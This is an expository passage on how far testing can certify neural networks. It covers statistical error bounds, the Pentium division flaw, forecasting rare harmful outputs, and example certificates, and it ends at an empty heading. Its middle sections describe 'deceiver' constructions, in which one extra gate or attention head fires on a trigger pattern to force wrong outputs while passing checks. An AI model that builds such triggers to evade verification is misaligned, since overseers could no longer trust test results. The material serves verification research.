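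AdderBoard shows how choosing a system by its test result weakens the bound. Its random pairs come from a fixed, public seed (a number that determines what a random generator produces), so every entrant can run the official test before submitting. Suppose an entrant trains 20 networks, each with an error rate of 0.03%, and their failures are unrelated. Each has about a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 pairs, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the entrant would naturally submit a network that passed. This can happen without cheating, and using a new seed after submission would prevent it.

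Test inputs often don't match the inputs a system receives in use. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites results for SATNet, a neural network that solves Sudoku puzzles. SATNet solved 98.3% of test puzzles that started with 31 to 42 digits filled in, but 3.2% of puzzles that started with 17 to 34. Both tests used the same Sudoku rules, and a larger sample of the easier puzzles would only have given a tighter interval around 98.3%.

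### The Pentium division flaw

Intel's Pentium processor had a fault in its division circuit that random testing was very unlikely to find. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced errors in his calculations with prime numbers to the chip. It divided using a lookup table that was missing five entries. Most divisions never used those entries, but 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 did, and the chip gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

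Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions gave a wrong result. A test of a million random divisions would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of finding the fault, and reaching a 95% chance would have taken 27 billion divisions. An engineer who knew how the chip divided could have found the missing entries much faster by checking its lookup table.

Intel concluded that a division fault in its chip would cause an error for an ordinary spreadsheet user once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, put the figure at once every 24 days because it assumed more divisions per day and numbers more typical of spreadsheets. Intel eventually offered replacements to everyone who asked and took a charge of $475 million.

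### Very low error rates

For civil airliners, regulators ask for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight from a critical system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over the thirty-year life of a fleet of a thousand aircraft.

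Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing for such a rate would take. They considered a control program that receives ten inputs per second and may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. The flight contains 360,000 inputs, so the permitted error rate is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A program exactly at that limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. By the 3/*n* rule, a test would have to run three times as long without a failure to support the limit with 95% confidence.

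Butler and Finelli's calculation has an exception that matters for small tasks, which is when a tester can run inputs much faster than the system receives them in use. If a system receives one input a month but a tester can run one in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls and similar systems already work at full speed in use. A small neural network that answers a million inputs per second is much closer to this exception.

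Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning, which starts from prior beliefs and updates them as evidence arrives. If an observer with no useful prior beliefs sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the observer should assign a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) to it running for another *t* hours without failure. After a thousand hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running for another thousand, but only about one chance in a million of running for another billion. To believe after a thousand-hour test that the program will probably run for a million hours, the observer must have believed it almost as strongly before the test.

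In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per use, though readers have often credited them with one. They observe that faster computers have made much longer tests practical, and add that doubts about the test equipment and the reference then become more important. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the reference shares a fault with the system, further passes will not reduce that chance.

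### Estimating rare outputs

Evaluators can learn more from each test by recording how close the system came to failing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that produced an acceptable answer once might produce a bad one on another run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each query produces a specified bad output. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probabilities among a much larger number of queries.

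The method takes the ten riskiest queries in the test and converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). It fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extends the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a bad output, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one-in-ten-thousand (10⁻⁴) chance. Making the group ten times smaller shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If that pattern holds, the next two tenfold reductions give exponents of about 2.7 and 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore produce a bad output about once in 60 runs, compared with about once in 10,000 runs for the riskiest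 of the first thousand.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, among other behaviours. When they forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts for these requests were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

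Such a forecast can warn developers about behaviour that never appeared in the test, but it has no guarantee comparable to the 3/*n* bound. It assumes that a line fitted to only ten queries continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in the test and in later use come from the same distribution. In most of their experiments, they measured the probability of a fixed harmful answer or of a keyword within it. This takes less computation than running each query many times, but the result may differ from how often the model gives useful instructions. The method also requires that each query the model passes have a measurable risk of failure. Lu's lookup function has no such risk to measure, because it returned the right element for 0 and 2 without coming any closer to the error at −1.

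### Can passing tests show that a system is perfect?

The bounds so far never reach zero. A tester who already thinks the system may have no failing inputs can, however, become more confident of this as it passes tests. Let *q* be the probability of perfection that the tester assigns before testing. A perfect system is certain to pass *n* tests, while an imperfect one with error rate *p* passes them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester doesn't know *p*, so the calculation uses the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over the values that an imperfect system might have, written E[(1 − *p*)^*n*]. Bayes' rule then gives

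P(perfect | *n* passes) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) E[(1 − *p*)^*n*]).

The answer depends on both *q* and how often the tester expects an imperfect system to fail. The table gives the probability that the system is perfect, given 2,000 independent passes, for three values of *q*.

| Assumed error rate if imperfect | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 99.6% | 99.95% | 99.99% |
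| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 88% | 99% |
| 42 in 335,922 | 12% | 56% | 92% |
| 1 in 335,922 | 10.1% | 50.1% | 90.1% |

With *q* at 50%, the same 2,000 passes can make the tester almost certain that the system is perfect or change almost nothing. The first row assumes that an imperfect system would usually fail within a few tests, so 2,000 passes look like strong evidence that the system is perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a prior that seems pessimistic about faulty systems can lead to an optimistic conclusion. The first row's assumption is also unrealistic for a network that developers have already trained and tested, because they would have noticed an error rate of 50%. If *q* is zero, it stays at zero after any number of passes. The Bayesian interval of Bowyer and colleagues has this property because it spreads its prior evenly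 over all accuracies and gives no weight to exactly 100%.

Strigini and Povyakalo avoid having to guess the error rate of an imperfect system by finding the worst case for a prediction. Suppose a system has passed a test, and the tester wants the probability that it will get through the same number of inputs again. If *x* is the chance that an imperfect system would have passed the original test, this probability is

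(*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*²) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*).

The lowest possible value is 83% for *q* = 50%, when *x* is about 0.41, and 97% for *q* = 90%. The tester can therefore make a useful prediction from *q* alone. The worst case falls back towards *q* as the prediction extends further into the future. Salako (2025) derives further worst-case predictions of this kind in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

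Passing tests may not raise *q*, the probability of perfection, because an imperfect system might have an error rate too small for any feasible test to reveal. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, asked the assessor for *q* and a belief about how small a nonzero error rate might be. They found the resulting worst case too pessimistic to be of much practical interest, so they proposed that the assessor rule out other implausible priors before seeing any test results.

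The probability of perfection is still worth estimating, because a perfect system won't fail however much it is used. For a 99% chance of handling 100 inputs without failure, a system needs an error rate of about 10⁻⁴, and for 10,000 inputs it needs about 10⁻⁶. A 99% probability of perfection is enough in both cases. The value of *q* has to come from evidence other than the tests, such as a simple design, a proof, or a record of similar programs from the same developers. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that such a record is uncertain, because nobody knows for sure that the earlier programs had no faults.

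A declared domain removes part of this difficulty. Strigini and Povyakalo note that an assessor usually can't establish a minimum error rate for imperfect software, but with uniform draws from *N* inputs, an imperfect system must have an error rate of at least 1/*N*. The bottom row of the table shows this rate for the histogram domain. Starting from *q* = 50%, a tester who drew 335,922 lists with repetition and saw no failure could claim at least a 73% probability of perfection, and three times as many draws would raise that to 95%. Running every list in the domain once would take no more tests than the first sample. If the model always gives the same answer to the same list, a full run with no failures would show that it is perfect on the domain, whatever the value of *q*.

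## How many examples it takes to rule out every wrong model

Random sampling finds a single failing input inefficiently, because the sample has to include most of the domain. A tester who chooses the inputs can use far fewer. For Lu's lookup function, the input −1 alone exposes the repair that lacks a lower bound. If a few chosen inputs could expose every wrong program, any program that passed them would be correct on the whole domain. Whether such a set exists depends on which wrong programs the tester has to consider.

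### Example certificates

The hypothesis class *H* is the set of functions that the system under test might be computing. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis ask how many labelled inputs it takes to rule out every function in *H* except the correct one. A set of labelled inputs that rules them out is called an example certificate. For every wrong function *h* in *H*, a certificate must contain at least one input from *E*_*h*, the set of inputs on which *h* fails. The certificate size is the number of inputs in the smallest certificate.

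The whole domain is always a certificate, because every wrong function fails on at least one input. The size of the smallest certificate depends on the class. If Lu's lookup function must be one of the two candidate repairs, the input −1 is a certificate by itself. If it could be any of the 4⁸ = 65,536 functions from the eight inputs to the four outputs, the only certificate is all eight inputs, because for each input there is a function that is wrong only on that input.

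The number of examples needed also depends on which function is correct. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) gives a class containing every function that outputs 1 on exactly one input, plus the function that always outputs 0. If the correct function outputs 1 on some input, that one example rules out every other function in the class. If the correct function always outputs 0, ruling out the others takes an example for every input in the domain.

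Certificate size is a newer name for an older idea. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) traces it to Goldman and Kearns, who studied the smallest number of examples a teacher needs and called it the teaching dimension. *Analysis of a Design Pattern for Teaching with Features and Labels* (2016) notes that Anthony and colleagues had defined an equivalent "specification number" in 1992.

A task with a small certificate can still need a large random sample. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) compares two functions on pairs of numbers. One outputs 1 when the first number is greater than or equal to the second, and the other only when it is strictly greater. They differ only when the two numbers are equal, so testing one equal pair, such as (7, 7), distinguishes them. Two random 16-bit numbers have a 1 in 65,536 chance of being equal, so a tester would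 need about 196,000 random pairs for a 95% chance of including an equal one.

### Wrong functions with separate errors

Suppose *H* contains *K* wrong functions and no two of them fail on the same input. An example rules out a function only if the function fails on it, so each example rules out at most one of the *K*. After fewer than *K* examples, at least one wrong function still matches every label, so the certificate size is at least *K*.

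This argument holds however cleverly the tester chooses the examples. It applies to any class that contains many wrong functions with separate errors, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that such functions are easy to build. They call them deceivers. (The term also covers any incorrect model that passes the checks applied to it.)

### One extra gate

A threshold gate adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set threshold. A threshold circuit is a network of these gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis consider any function of *n* bits that a circuit of depth *d* can compute with at most *k* gates, where *d* is at least 2. They prove that the function's certificate size among circuits of the same depth with at most *k* + 1 gates is at least 2^*n*, the size of the whole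 domain.

The proof adds one gate that detects a particular pattern of bits. For the three-bit pattern 101, the gate checks whether *x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ is at least 2, which is true only of 101. The new gate feeds into the output gate with a weight large enough to outweigh everything else, so it forces the circuit's output to 1 or 0 when the pattern appears. On every other input, the new gate outputs 0 and the circuit's output is unchanged.

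If the pattern specifies all *n* bits, the altered circuit can be wrong on exactly one input. There is such a circuit for every input, so a certificate must include every input. Shorter patterns give fewer altered circuits, each with more errors. A pattern of *t* bits matches 2^(*n*−*t*) inputs, and if the circuit always outputs the answer that is correct less often among them, it is wrong on at least half of them.

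Allowing one more gate can raise the number of inputs needed to certify a function from a small fraction to all of them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give a function that outputs 1 when either exactly one bit or all *n* bits are 1, which two gates are enough to compute. Among all circuits with at most two gates and depth two, its smallest certificate consists of the inputs with 0, 1, 2, *n* − 1 or *n* ones. For *n* = 20, that is 232 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. If the circuit might have a third gate, the tester needs all 1,048,576.

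The 232 examples therefore support a claim of full correctness only if there is also evidence that the circuit has at most two gates. Developers usually train networks larger than the task requires, so a tester can rarely assume a network has no spare capacity.

### One extra attention head

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar theorem for transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or coordinates, for each position in its input, and its attention heads copy information between positions. They add one attention head to the last layer and six coordinates to each position, with no extra layers or numerical precision. For every function that the original architecture can compute, the certificate size in the enlarged architecture is again at least 2^*t*, for any *t* up to the number of input bits.

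Four of the new coordinates mark whether each position matches the trigger pattern, conflicts with it, or lies outside it. The new head scores conflicting positions 2, matching positions 1, and other positions 0, then reads only from the positions with the highest score. It therefore returns 0 if any bit conflicts with the pattern and 1 if none does. The last two coordinates carry copies of this result to the output, where they force a fixed answer. The construction needs two copies because subtracting the largest representable number once from an equally large score leaves zero, which still counts as a "yes".

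This proof uses hard attention, in which a head reads only from the top-scoring positions. Language models normally use soft attention, which gives every position some weight, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

### Allowing some errors

A tester needs far fewer examples if it only has to rule out functions with an error rate above *ε* on uniformly drawn inputs. Such a function passes *m* random examples with probability below (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*εm*). If the class contains |*H*| functions, the expected number of these functions that pass is less than |*H*| e^(−*εm*). Once *m* reaches ln|*H*| / *ε*, the expected number is below 1, so some sample of that size must rule out all of them.

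The number of examples stays manageable because it grows with the logarithm of |*H*|. Each extra bit in a model's description at most doubles |*H*| and so adds at most 0.69 to ln|*H*|. For a network with 205,131 parameters of 16 bits each, ln|*H*| is at most about 2.3 million, so 230 million examples would be enough for an error rate of 1%. The 3/*n* rule requires only 300 random tests for a single network, but this certificate covers every network in the class, including one trained or selected using those same examples.

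A fixed error rate is a weak standard for large domains because the number of failing inputs it permits doubles with each extra input bit. A 1% rate allows 21 million failing inputs on a 31-bit domain and 1.4 billion on a 37-bit domain.

If the tester limits the number of failing inputs instead of their share, the number of examples needed again grows exponentially with the number of input bits. Suppose the tester accepts up to 1,023 failing inputs on a 31-bit domain. A trigger pattern of 20 bits matches 2,048 inputs, and each deceiver fails on at least 1,024 of them, which exceeds the limit. There are 2²⁰ such patterns, so the tester needs more than a million examples. With the same limit on a 37-bit domain, the tester needs at least 67 million.

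### Networks trained to check sums

These theorems concern functions that somebody could build, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small transformers to check binary addition and see what training produces. Each input contains two numbers and a proposed sum, and the network has to accept the sum if it is correct and reject it otherwise. They trained 150 networks for each number length (8, 10 and 12 bits).

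The researchers gave the networks considerable help by also training them to predict the correct sum bits and the carries. Every 500 training steps, they ran two fixed checks, one on number pairs from the training set and one on separate validation pairs. For each pair, a check included the correct sum and every proposed sum that differed from it in one bit. At 10 bits, each check contained 20,000 pairs, or 240,000 examples. They accepted a network only if it made no errors on either check.

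They then tested the accepted networks on the held-out quarter of all number pairs, again using the correct sum and versions of it with one bit changed.

| Bits per number | Networks with held-out errors | Median errors among those networks | Fewest examples that expose them all | Held-out examples | Full domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1 of 150 | 2 | 1 | 163,840 | 34 million |
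| 10 | 10 of 150 | 5 | 10 | 3,145,728 | 2.1 billion |
| 12 | 44 of 150 | 15.5 | 40 | 58,720,256 | 137 billion |

At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty networks failed on the same held-out example, so exposing all ten takes a minimum of ten examples, one from each network's errors. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty networks had entirely separate errors.

The researchers could choose the ten examples only because they had already run the whole pool and knew where the errors were. A tester without that knowledge would need far more. At 10 bits, a uniform sample must contain 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the held-out pool, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error from each of the ten networks. The sample must be this large mainly because one network makes only a single error.

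Random sampling can still work when every wrong model fails on different inputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also built 1,024 deceivers for 10-bit addition, one for each value of the first number, which accept any proposed sum when the first number has that value. No two fail on the same input, so a certificate needs at least 1,024 examples. But each deceiver fails on about one input in a thousand, so by the same kind of calculation, about 10,000 random examples would probably expose all of them. The trained networks were harder to catch because they failed on fewer inputs.

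The held-out pool at 10 bits is 0.15% of the full domain. It contains no proposed sums with two or more wrong bits and no number pairs from the training or validation sets. The other 140 networks made no errors on the pool but could still fail elsewhere, so ten is the minimum number of imperfect networks.

### When a few examples are enough

Restricting the class of possible models can greatly reduce the number of examples needed for certification. Linear functions over bits are one such class. A function *f* that takes *n* bits and returns one bit is linear if *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) for every pair of inputs, where + adds position by position without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) shows that every such function is a parity, which returns 1 if the number of ones in some fixed set of positions is odd and 0 otherwise.

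Let *e*_*i* be the input with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. Any input is a sum of these *n* basis inputs, so linearity gives

*f*(*x*) = *x*₁*f*(*e*₁) + … + *x*_*n* *f*(*e*_*n*).

If *f* is linear modulo 2, with *f*(100) = 1, *f*(010) = 0 and *f*(001) = 1, then *f*(111) must be 1 + 0 + 1 = 0 (mod 2). For 20-bit inputs, 20 such examples, one for each bit, determine *f* on all 1,048,576 inputs.

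The tester has run only 20 inputs, so the claim about the other 1,048,556 depends entirely on the premise that the function is linear on the whole domain. A proof based on the system's weights or code might establish that premise.

Sampling can establish an approximate version. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test picks two inputs *x* and *y* at random and accepts the function *f* if *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*). *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls it the unofficial beginning of property testing, the study of how to check a property of a large object by examining a small part of it.

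A linear function always passes. O'Donnell proves that if a function passes with probability at least 1 − *ε*, it agrees with some linear function on all but a share *ε* of inputs. For each set *S* of positions, let *c*_*S* be the share of inputs on which *f* agrees with the parity of *S*, minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of all the *c*_*S* add up to 1, and the probability of passing is

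1/2 + (1/2) Σ *c*_*S*³.

If this is at least 1 − *ε*, then Σ *c*_*S*³ is at least 1 − 2*ε*. Σ *c*_*S*³ is also at most the largest *c*_*S* times Σ *c*_*S*², which equals the largest *c*_*S* because Σ *c*_*S*² = 1. So some parity has *c*_*S* of at least 1 − 2*ε*, and *f* disagrees with it on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.

If a function passes 3,000 independent rounds, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it agrees with a linear function on at least 99.9% of inputs. This takes 9,000 runs, however long the inputs are. Passing doesn't show that the function is exactly linear. If a 20-bit function is linear except on one input, each round has about a three-in-a-million chance of detecting the fault. A 95% chance of detecting it would take about a million rounds, or three million runs, which is three times the number of possible inputs.

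Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found a way to use a program that is only nearly linear. To get the answer for *x*, the user picks a random *y* and computes *f*(*y*) + *f*(*x* + *y*). Both inputs are uniformly random, so the chance that the program fails on either one is at most 2*ε*, even if it always fails on *x*. With *ε* = 0.1%, this gives the nearby linear function's answer at least 99.8% of the time on every input, and the user can repeat it with new random values of *y* and take the majority answer. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) describes how to combine the two methods by testing a program and then correcting it if it passes. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) includes a formal treatment of the same results.

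A tester can use this method to find the nearby function's values on the *n* basis inputs and compare them with the specification. If they match, the original program is probably right on nearly all inputs, though it may still fail on a few, and the corrected procedure is very likely to be right on any input.

### Does training produce the worst cases?

The obvious objection to the one-gate theorem is that it covers every possible circuit, while training might produce only a small fraction of them. A gate that recognises one exact pattern and reverses the answer looks like something a person would have to insert. If training almost never produces circuits with such a gate, a modest set of examples might rule out all the wrong circuits that it does produce.

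Knowing the training method can also narrow the class of possible models. György and colleagues consider a method that separates two groups of points with the boundary farthest from both. They prove that, for any linear classifier on *d*-bit inputs, a chosen set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples makes this method produce exactly that classifier. Instead of coverage, this result relies on the premise that the developer used this method on those examples. They expect the same examples to work very poorly for a neural network with several layers, and note that more powerful learners need larger sets.

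The addition experiment gives the objection some support. At 10 bits, 140 of the 150 networks made no held-out errors, and 90% of the errors involved either a correct sum or a change to one of its three highest bits, though those examples make up only a third of the pool. A tester who noticed this pattern could search more efficiently.

But the trained networks did mostly fail on different inputs from one another, which is the property that makes certificates large. Running every example that targeted the high bits would still have missed one faulty network at 12 bits, which made no errors on them. The objection also doesn't apply when someone edits a network deliberately, because that person can build the deceivers in the proof.

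The number of faulty networks rose from 1 to 44 partly because the held-out pool is 358 times as large at 12 bits as at 8 bits, so a network with the same error rate is much more likely to fail at least once. Across all 150 networks, the number of distinct errors divided by the number of tests is about one in 12 million at 8 bits and one in 3.5 million at 12 bits. The error rate therefore rose by a factor of about 3.5, but the 8-bit figure comes from only two errors.

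Back de Luca and Fountoulakis say that their experiment doesn't establish how certificate size grows for trained networks, and they leave open whether training biases make certification easier than the worst case. Their 150 networks per length are only a small part of what training can produce, so a few examples that expose every known faulty network may miss others. A tester can't assume that training rules out faulty networks that pass the tester's examples until someone can describe the full set of networks training can produce and show that it contains none of them.

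Another suggestion is to give the tester more than labelled examples, such as counterexamples from a trusted verifier or access to a network's intermediate computations. The lower bounds concern only what someone can infer from inputs and outputs, so they do not cover these methods.

### The case for exact learning

György and colleagues argue that for deductive reasoning, developers should aim for correctness on every well-formed input instead of a low average error. They call this exact learning, a term from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s.

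The main argument is that developers of general-purpose systems don't know which inputs users will send, so no single distribution is the right one to optimise for. Deductive tasks also have definite answers, and formal systems show that error-free deduction is possible. A developer who achieves it no longer has to decide which failures are acceptable.

A transformer trained on small logic puzzles illustrates the problem. Two generators could each produce every puzzle in the space, but with different frequencies. After training on puzzles and worked solutions from the first generator, the transformer scored 100% on 2,048 new puzzles from that generator and 99.9% on puzzles from the second. The errors on the second generator's puzzles show that the transformer hadn't learned the rules exactly, which the first test didn't reveal.

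György and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may eventually remove enough errors for most practical purposes, but they argue that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable when one could be catastrophic. This argument is weaker for a task where an occasional error does little harm and a person can correct it.

They also accept that exact learning is hard to verify. To confirm that a network compares two *m*-bit numbers correctly, a tester might have to run all 2^(2*m*) pairs. They answer that exactness can still be a useful goal for designing learning methods, even when nobody can check whether a particular network has reached it. But a user who has to rely on that network still needs the check, and running every pair is feasible only when *m* is small.

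## What a test of every input supports

Suppose the declared domain contains the *N* inputs *x*₁ to *x*_*N*. The claim that *f*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) for every *x* in the domain means the same as the *N* claims *f*(*x*₁) = *s*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*_*N*) = *s*(*x*_*N*) taken together. A tester who has confirmed each one, and who knows that the list is complete, can assert the general claim without needing a distribution, a confidence level or a hypothesis class.

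### Perfect induction

Older logic books use the term "perfect induction" for reaching a general conclusion by examining every case. Ordinary induction reaches one from only some of the cases. John Stuart Mill thought perfect induction shouldn't be called induction, because it infers nothing new and only restates known facts in a shorter form. One of his examples is a person who observes each planet in turn and concludes that all the planets shine by the sun's light.

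Mill was right that the conclusion goes no further than the observations. For a tester this is an advantage, because a conclusion that adds nothing to the evidence can't add anything false. The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons replied that even if perfect induction only abbreviates the observations, science and everyday life constantly need the abbreviation, since otherwise people would have to recite every case. For example, someone about to give a network one particular list can rely on the statement that the network is correct on all 335,922 lists, without reading the table of results.

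Jevons wrote in *The Principles of Science* (1877) that "perfect knowledge alone can give certainty" (quoted in Today in Science History), and that perfect knowledge of nature would be infinite and so beyond human reach. People can know every member of a small declared domain because they define it. In nature, a list of known members may be incomplete. When Mill published his example of the planets in 1843, a check of every known planet would have missed Neptune, which astronomers discovered in 1846.

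### What a tester can calculate from complete results

A complete run gives the tester a table that lists every input with the system's answer and the correct answer. From this table, the tester can find *E*, the exact set of failing inputs, and calculate the error rate for any distribution *μ* by adding up the probabilities of the inputs in *E*. This works without running the system again, even for distributions that nobody had thought of when the test ran.

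Testers often know only roughly how inputs will be distributed. If no input is more than *c* times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling, the error rate is at most *c*|*E*|/*N*, where |*E*| is the number of failing inputs and *N* is the total number of inputs. For example, if a network fails on 42 of 335,922 lists and *c* is 100, its error rate is at most 1.25%. If any input fails, no useful limit holds for every distribution, because a user might send only failing inputs.

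Complete tables also allow exact comparisons between two systems, A and B. B's error rate is at most A's under every distribution if and only if A also fails on every input that B fails on. If B fails on even one input that A gets right, a user who sends mostly that input is better off with A. A developer who retrains a network can therefore check whether the new version fails on any input that the old one got right, even if it makes fewer errors in total.

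When answers are numbers, the largest error in the table is the largest that any user can encounter on the domain. The table doesn't show why an answer is wrong, so finding the cause may take other work.

### The histogram networks

Lee and colleagues did that work for the histogram program that scored 100% on its sampled test but answered six for seven copies of 4. They followed the calculation through the extracted Python code. One operation marks every position that contains a 4 and adds one for each, which correctly gives seven. The program then scores each available answer label and returns the one with the highest score. No training example needed a 7, so the labels run only from 1 to 6 and the program can't return seven.

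Only six lists in the domain need a 7, one for each value repeated seven times. A uniform random sample of 20,000 lists has about a 69% chance of containing none of them, so a gap like this is likely when developers rely on random examples.

The network that failed on 42 lists was a second one of the same design, trained from a different seed. The table groups that network's results by how many times the most frequent value occurs.

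| Occurrences of the most frequent value | Lists | Failures | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 335,700 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 216 | 36 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

A missing label 7 would explain the six failures in the bottom row but not the other 36, because those lists needed only labels up to 6, and the network had a label 6. If Lee and colleagues had stopped at the explanation they found for seven copies of 4, they might have added the missing label and assumed the problem was solved.

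The table also gives the error rate for other mixes of lists. If the lists within each row are equally likely, the error rate is *p*₆/6 + *p*₇, where *p*₆ and *p*₇ are the probabilities that a list's most frequent value occurs six and seven times. For example, if 1% of an application's lists contain some value six times and 0.1% contain one seven times, the network fails on about 0.27% of them, more than twenty times its rate on uniformly drawn lists.

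Lee and colleagues then changed the training data so that 45% of examples had a high count. In 60% of those, all the values were the same, and in the rest, one value filled at least half the positions. They retrained the whole network from five seeds, including those of both earlier networks. None of the five resulting networks made a mistake on any of the 335,922 lists.

For the fully tested seed, the change removed exactly 42 failures and introduced none. The seed of the program that answered six had at least one failure before the change and none afterwards. Lee and colleagues don't report how the other three seeds did on the full domain before the change, so the effect of the new data on them is unknown.

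The retrained program reaches the right answer for seven copies of 4 in a roundabout way. It still counts seven, but the contribution from that count favours the label 6. Another operation adds up the counts at all seven positions to get 49, and the contribution from this total puts the label 7 ahead, by 67.8 to 54.4. Someone reading the code would find it hard to predict whether this arrangement works on every list. A complete test can settle the question without anyone having to understand the arithmetic. (The five complete tests covered the neural networks themselves, not the Python code extracted from them.)

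### The sorting networks, and the difference between inputs and seeds

The same approach worked much less well for sorting. The sorting program that Lee and colleagues first selected had also scored 100% on its sampled test, but it returned 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 when given six copies of 3. Networks trained from five seeds on ordinary random examples each failed on 4 to 20 of the 19,530 lists in the domain.

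These networks would have been hard to tell apart by sampling. On a sample of 2,000 different lists, the network with 4 failures would get a perfect score about 65% of the time, and the one with 20 failures about 12% of the time.

Lee and colleagues tried six new mixtures of training data, each with the same five seeds. Three added lists with high counts, as in the histogram repair. A fourth added lists like those on which earlier networks had failed. The last two, called coverage mixtures here, kept a varied base of random lists without duplicates and added both kinds of difficult list. The percentage is the target share of difficult lists in each mixture.

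| Training data | Failures for each of the five seeds | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary random lists | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| High counts, 45% | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| High counts, 15% | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| High counts, 30% | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| Earlier failures, 30% | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 |
| Coverage, 30% | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
| Coverage, 50% | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

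Judging the 45% high-count mixture as a repair required a complete test. After retraining, all five networks correctly sorted the five lists made of six identical values, the cases the mixture was meant to fix. A tester who reran only those lists would have reported success, but the mean number of failures over the whole domain had more than quadrupled. Lee and colleagues suggest that the repeated difficult lists had displaced other useful examples from the training data.

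One of the thirty or so retrained networks, from the 30% coverage mixture, made no mistakes. Choosing it from so many doesn't weaken the claim that it sorts every list in the domain correctly, because the test covered every list and the network gives the same answer each time. A network chosen in the same way for the addition contest might only have been lucky with the sample it was tested on.

Testing all 19,530 lists covers every input, but the five training seeds are only a sample of those a developer might use, and only one produced a perfect network. If the seeds behave like random draws, the exact 95% interval for the training recipe's success rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. Even this interval is too favorable, because the recipe stands out only after comparison with five others. When Lee and colleagues raised the share of difficult lists from 30% to 50%, the seed that had produced the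 perfect network produced one with 14 failures.

It is unclear whether the 30% coverage mixture improves on ordinary data. Networks trained on the mixture averaged 15 failures, compared with 11 for ordinary data, but one seed produced 68 of the mixture's 75 failures. Compared with ordinary training on the same seed, three networks had fewer failures, one had the same number, and one had many more. It would take more seeds to distinguish an unreliable improvement from chance.

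The evidence for the histogram recipe is better, with five successes in five attempts, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is still only 55%. Each of the five networks is correct on all 335,922 lists. A sixth might not be, so a developer who trains one has to test it.

One seed's success was also a poor guide to the others in double histogram, a task that labels each value with the number of distinct values that occur equally often. After Lee and colleagues changed the training data, five seeds finished with sampled scores of 32%, 92%, 77%, 97% and 100%. The network that scored 100% had no failures that they could find on any list of up to seven values, but the other four, trained the same way, failed on some of the sampled inputs.

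An unreliable training recipe may be good enough for a developer who needs only one working network, because the developer can keep training until one passes the complete test. The 35 retraining runs for histogram and sorting took an estimated 3 to 8 hours of GPU time, or about 5 to 14 minutes each. Without the complete test, the developer would have trouble telling the perfect sorting network from those with one or two failures.

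### Maximum errors and largest errors found

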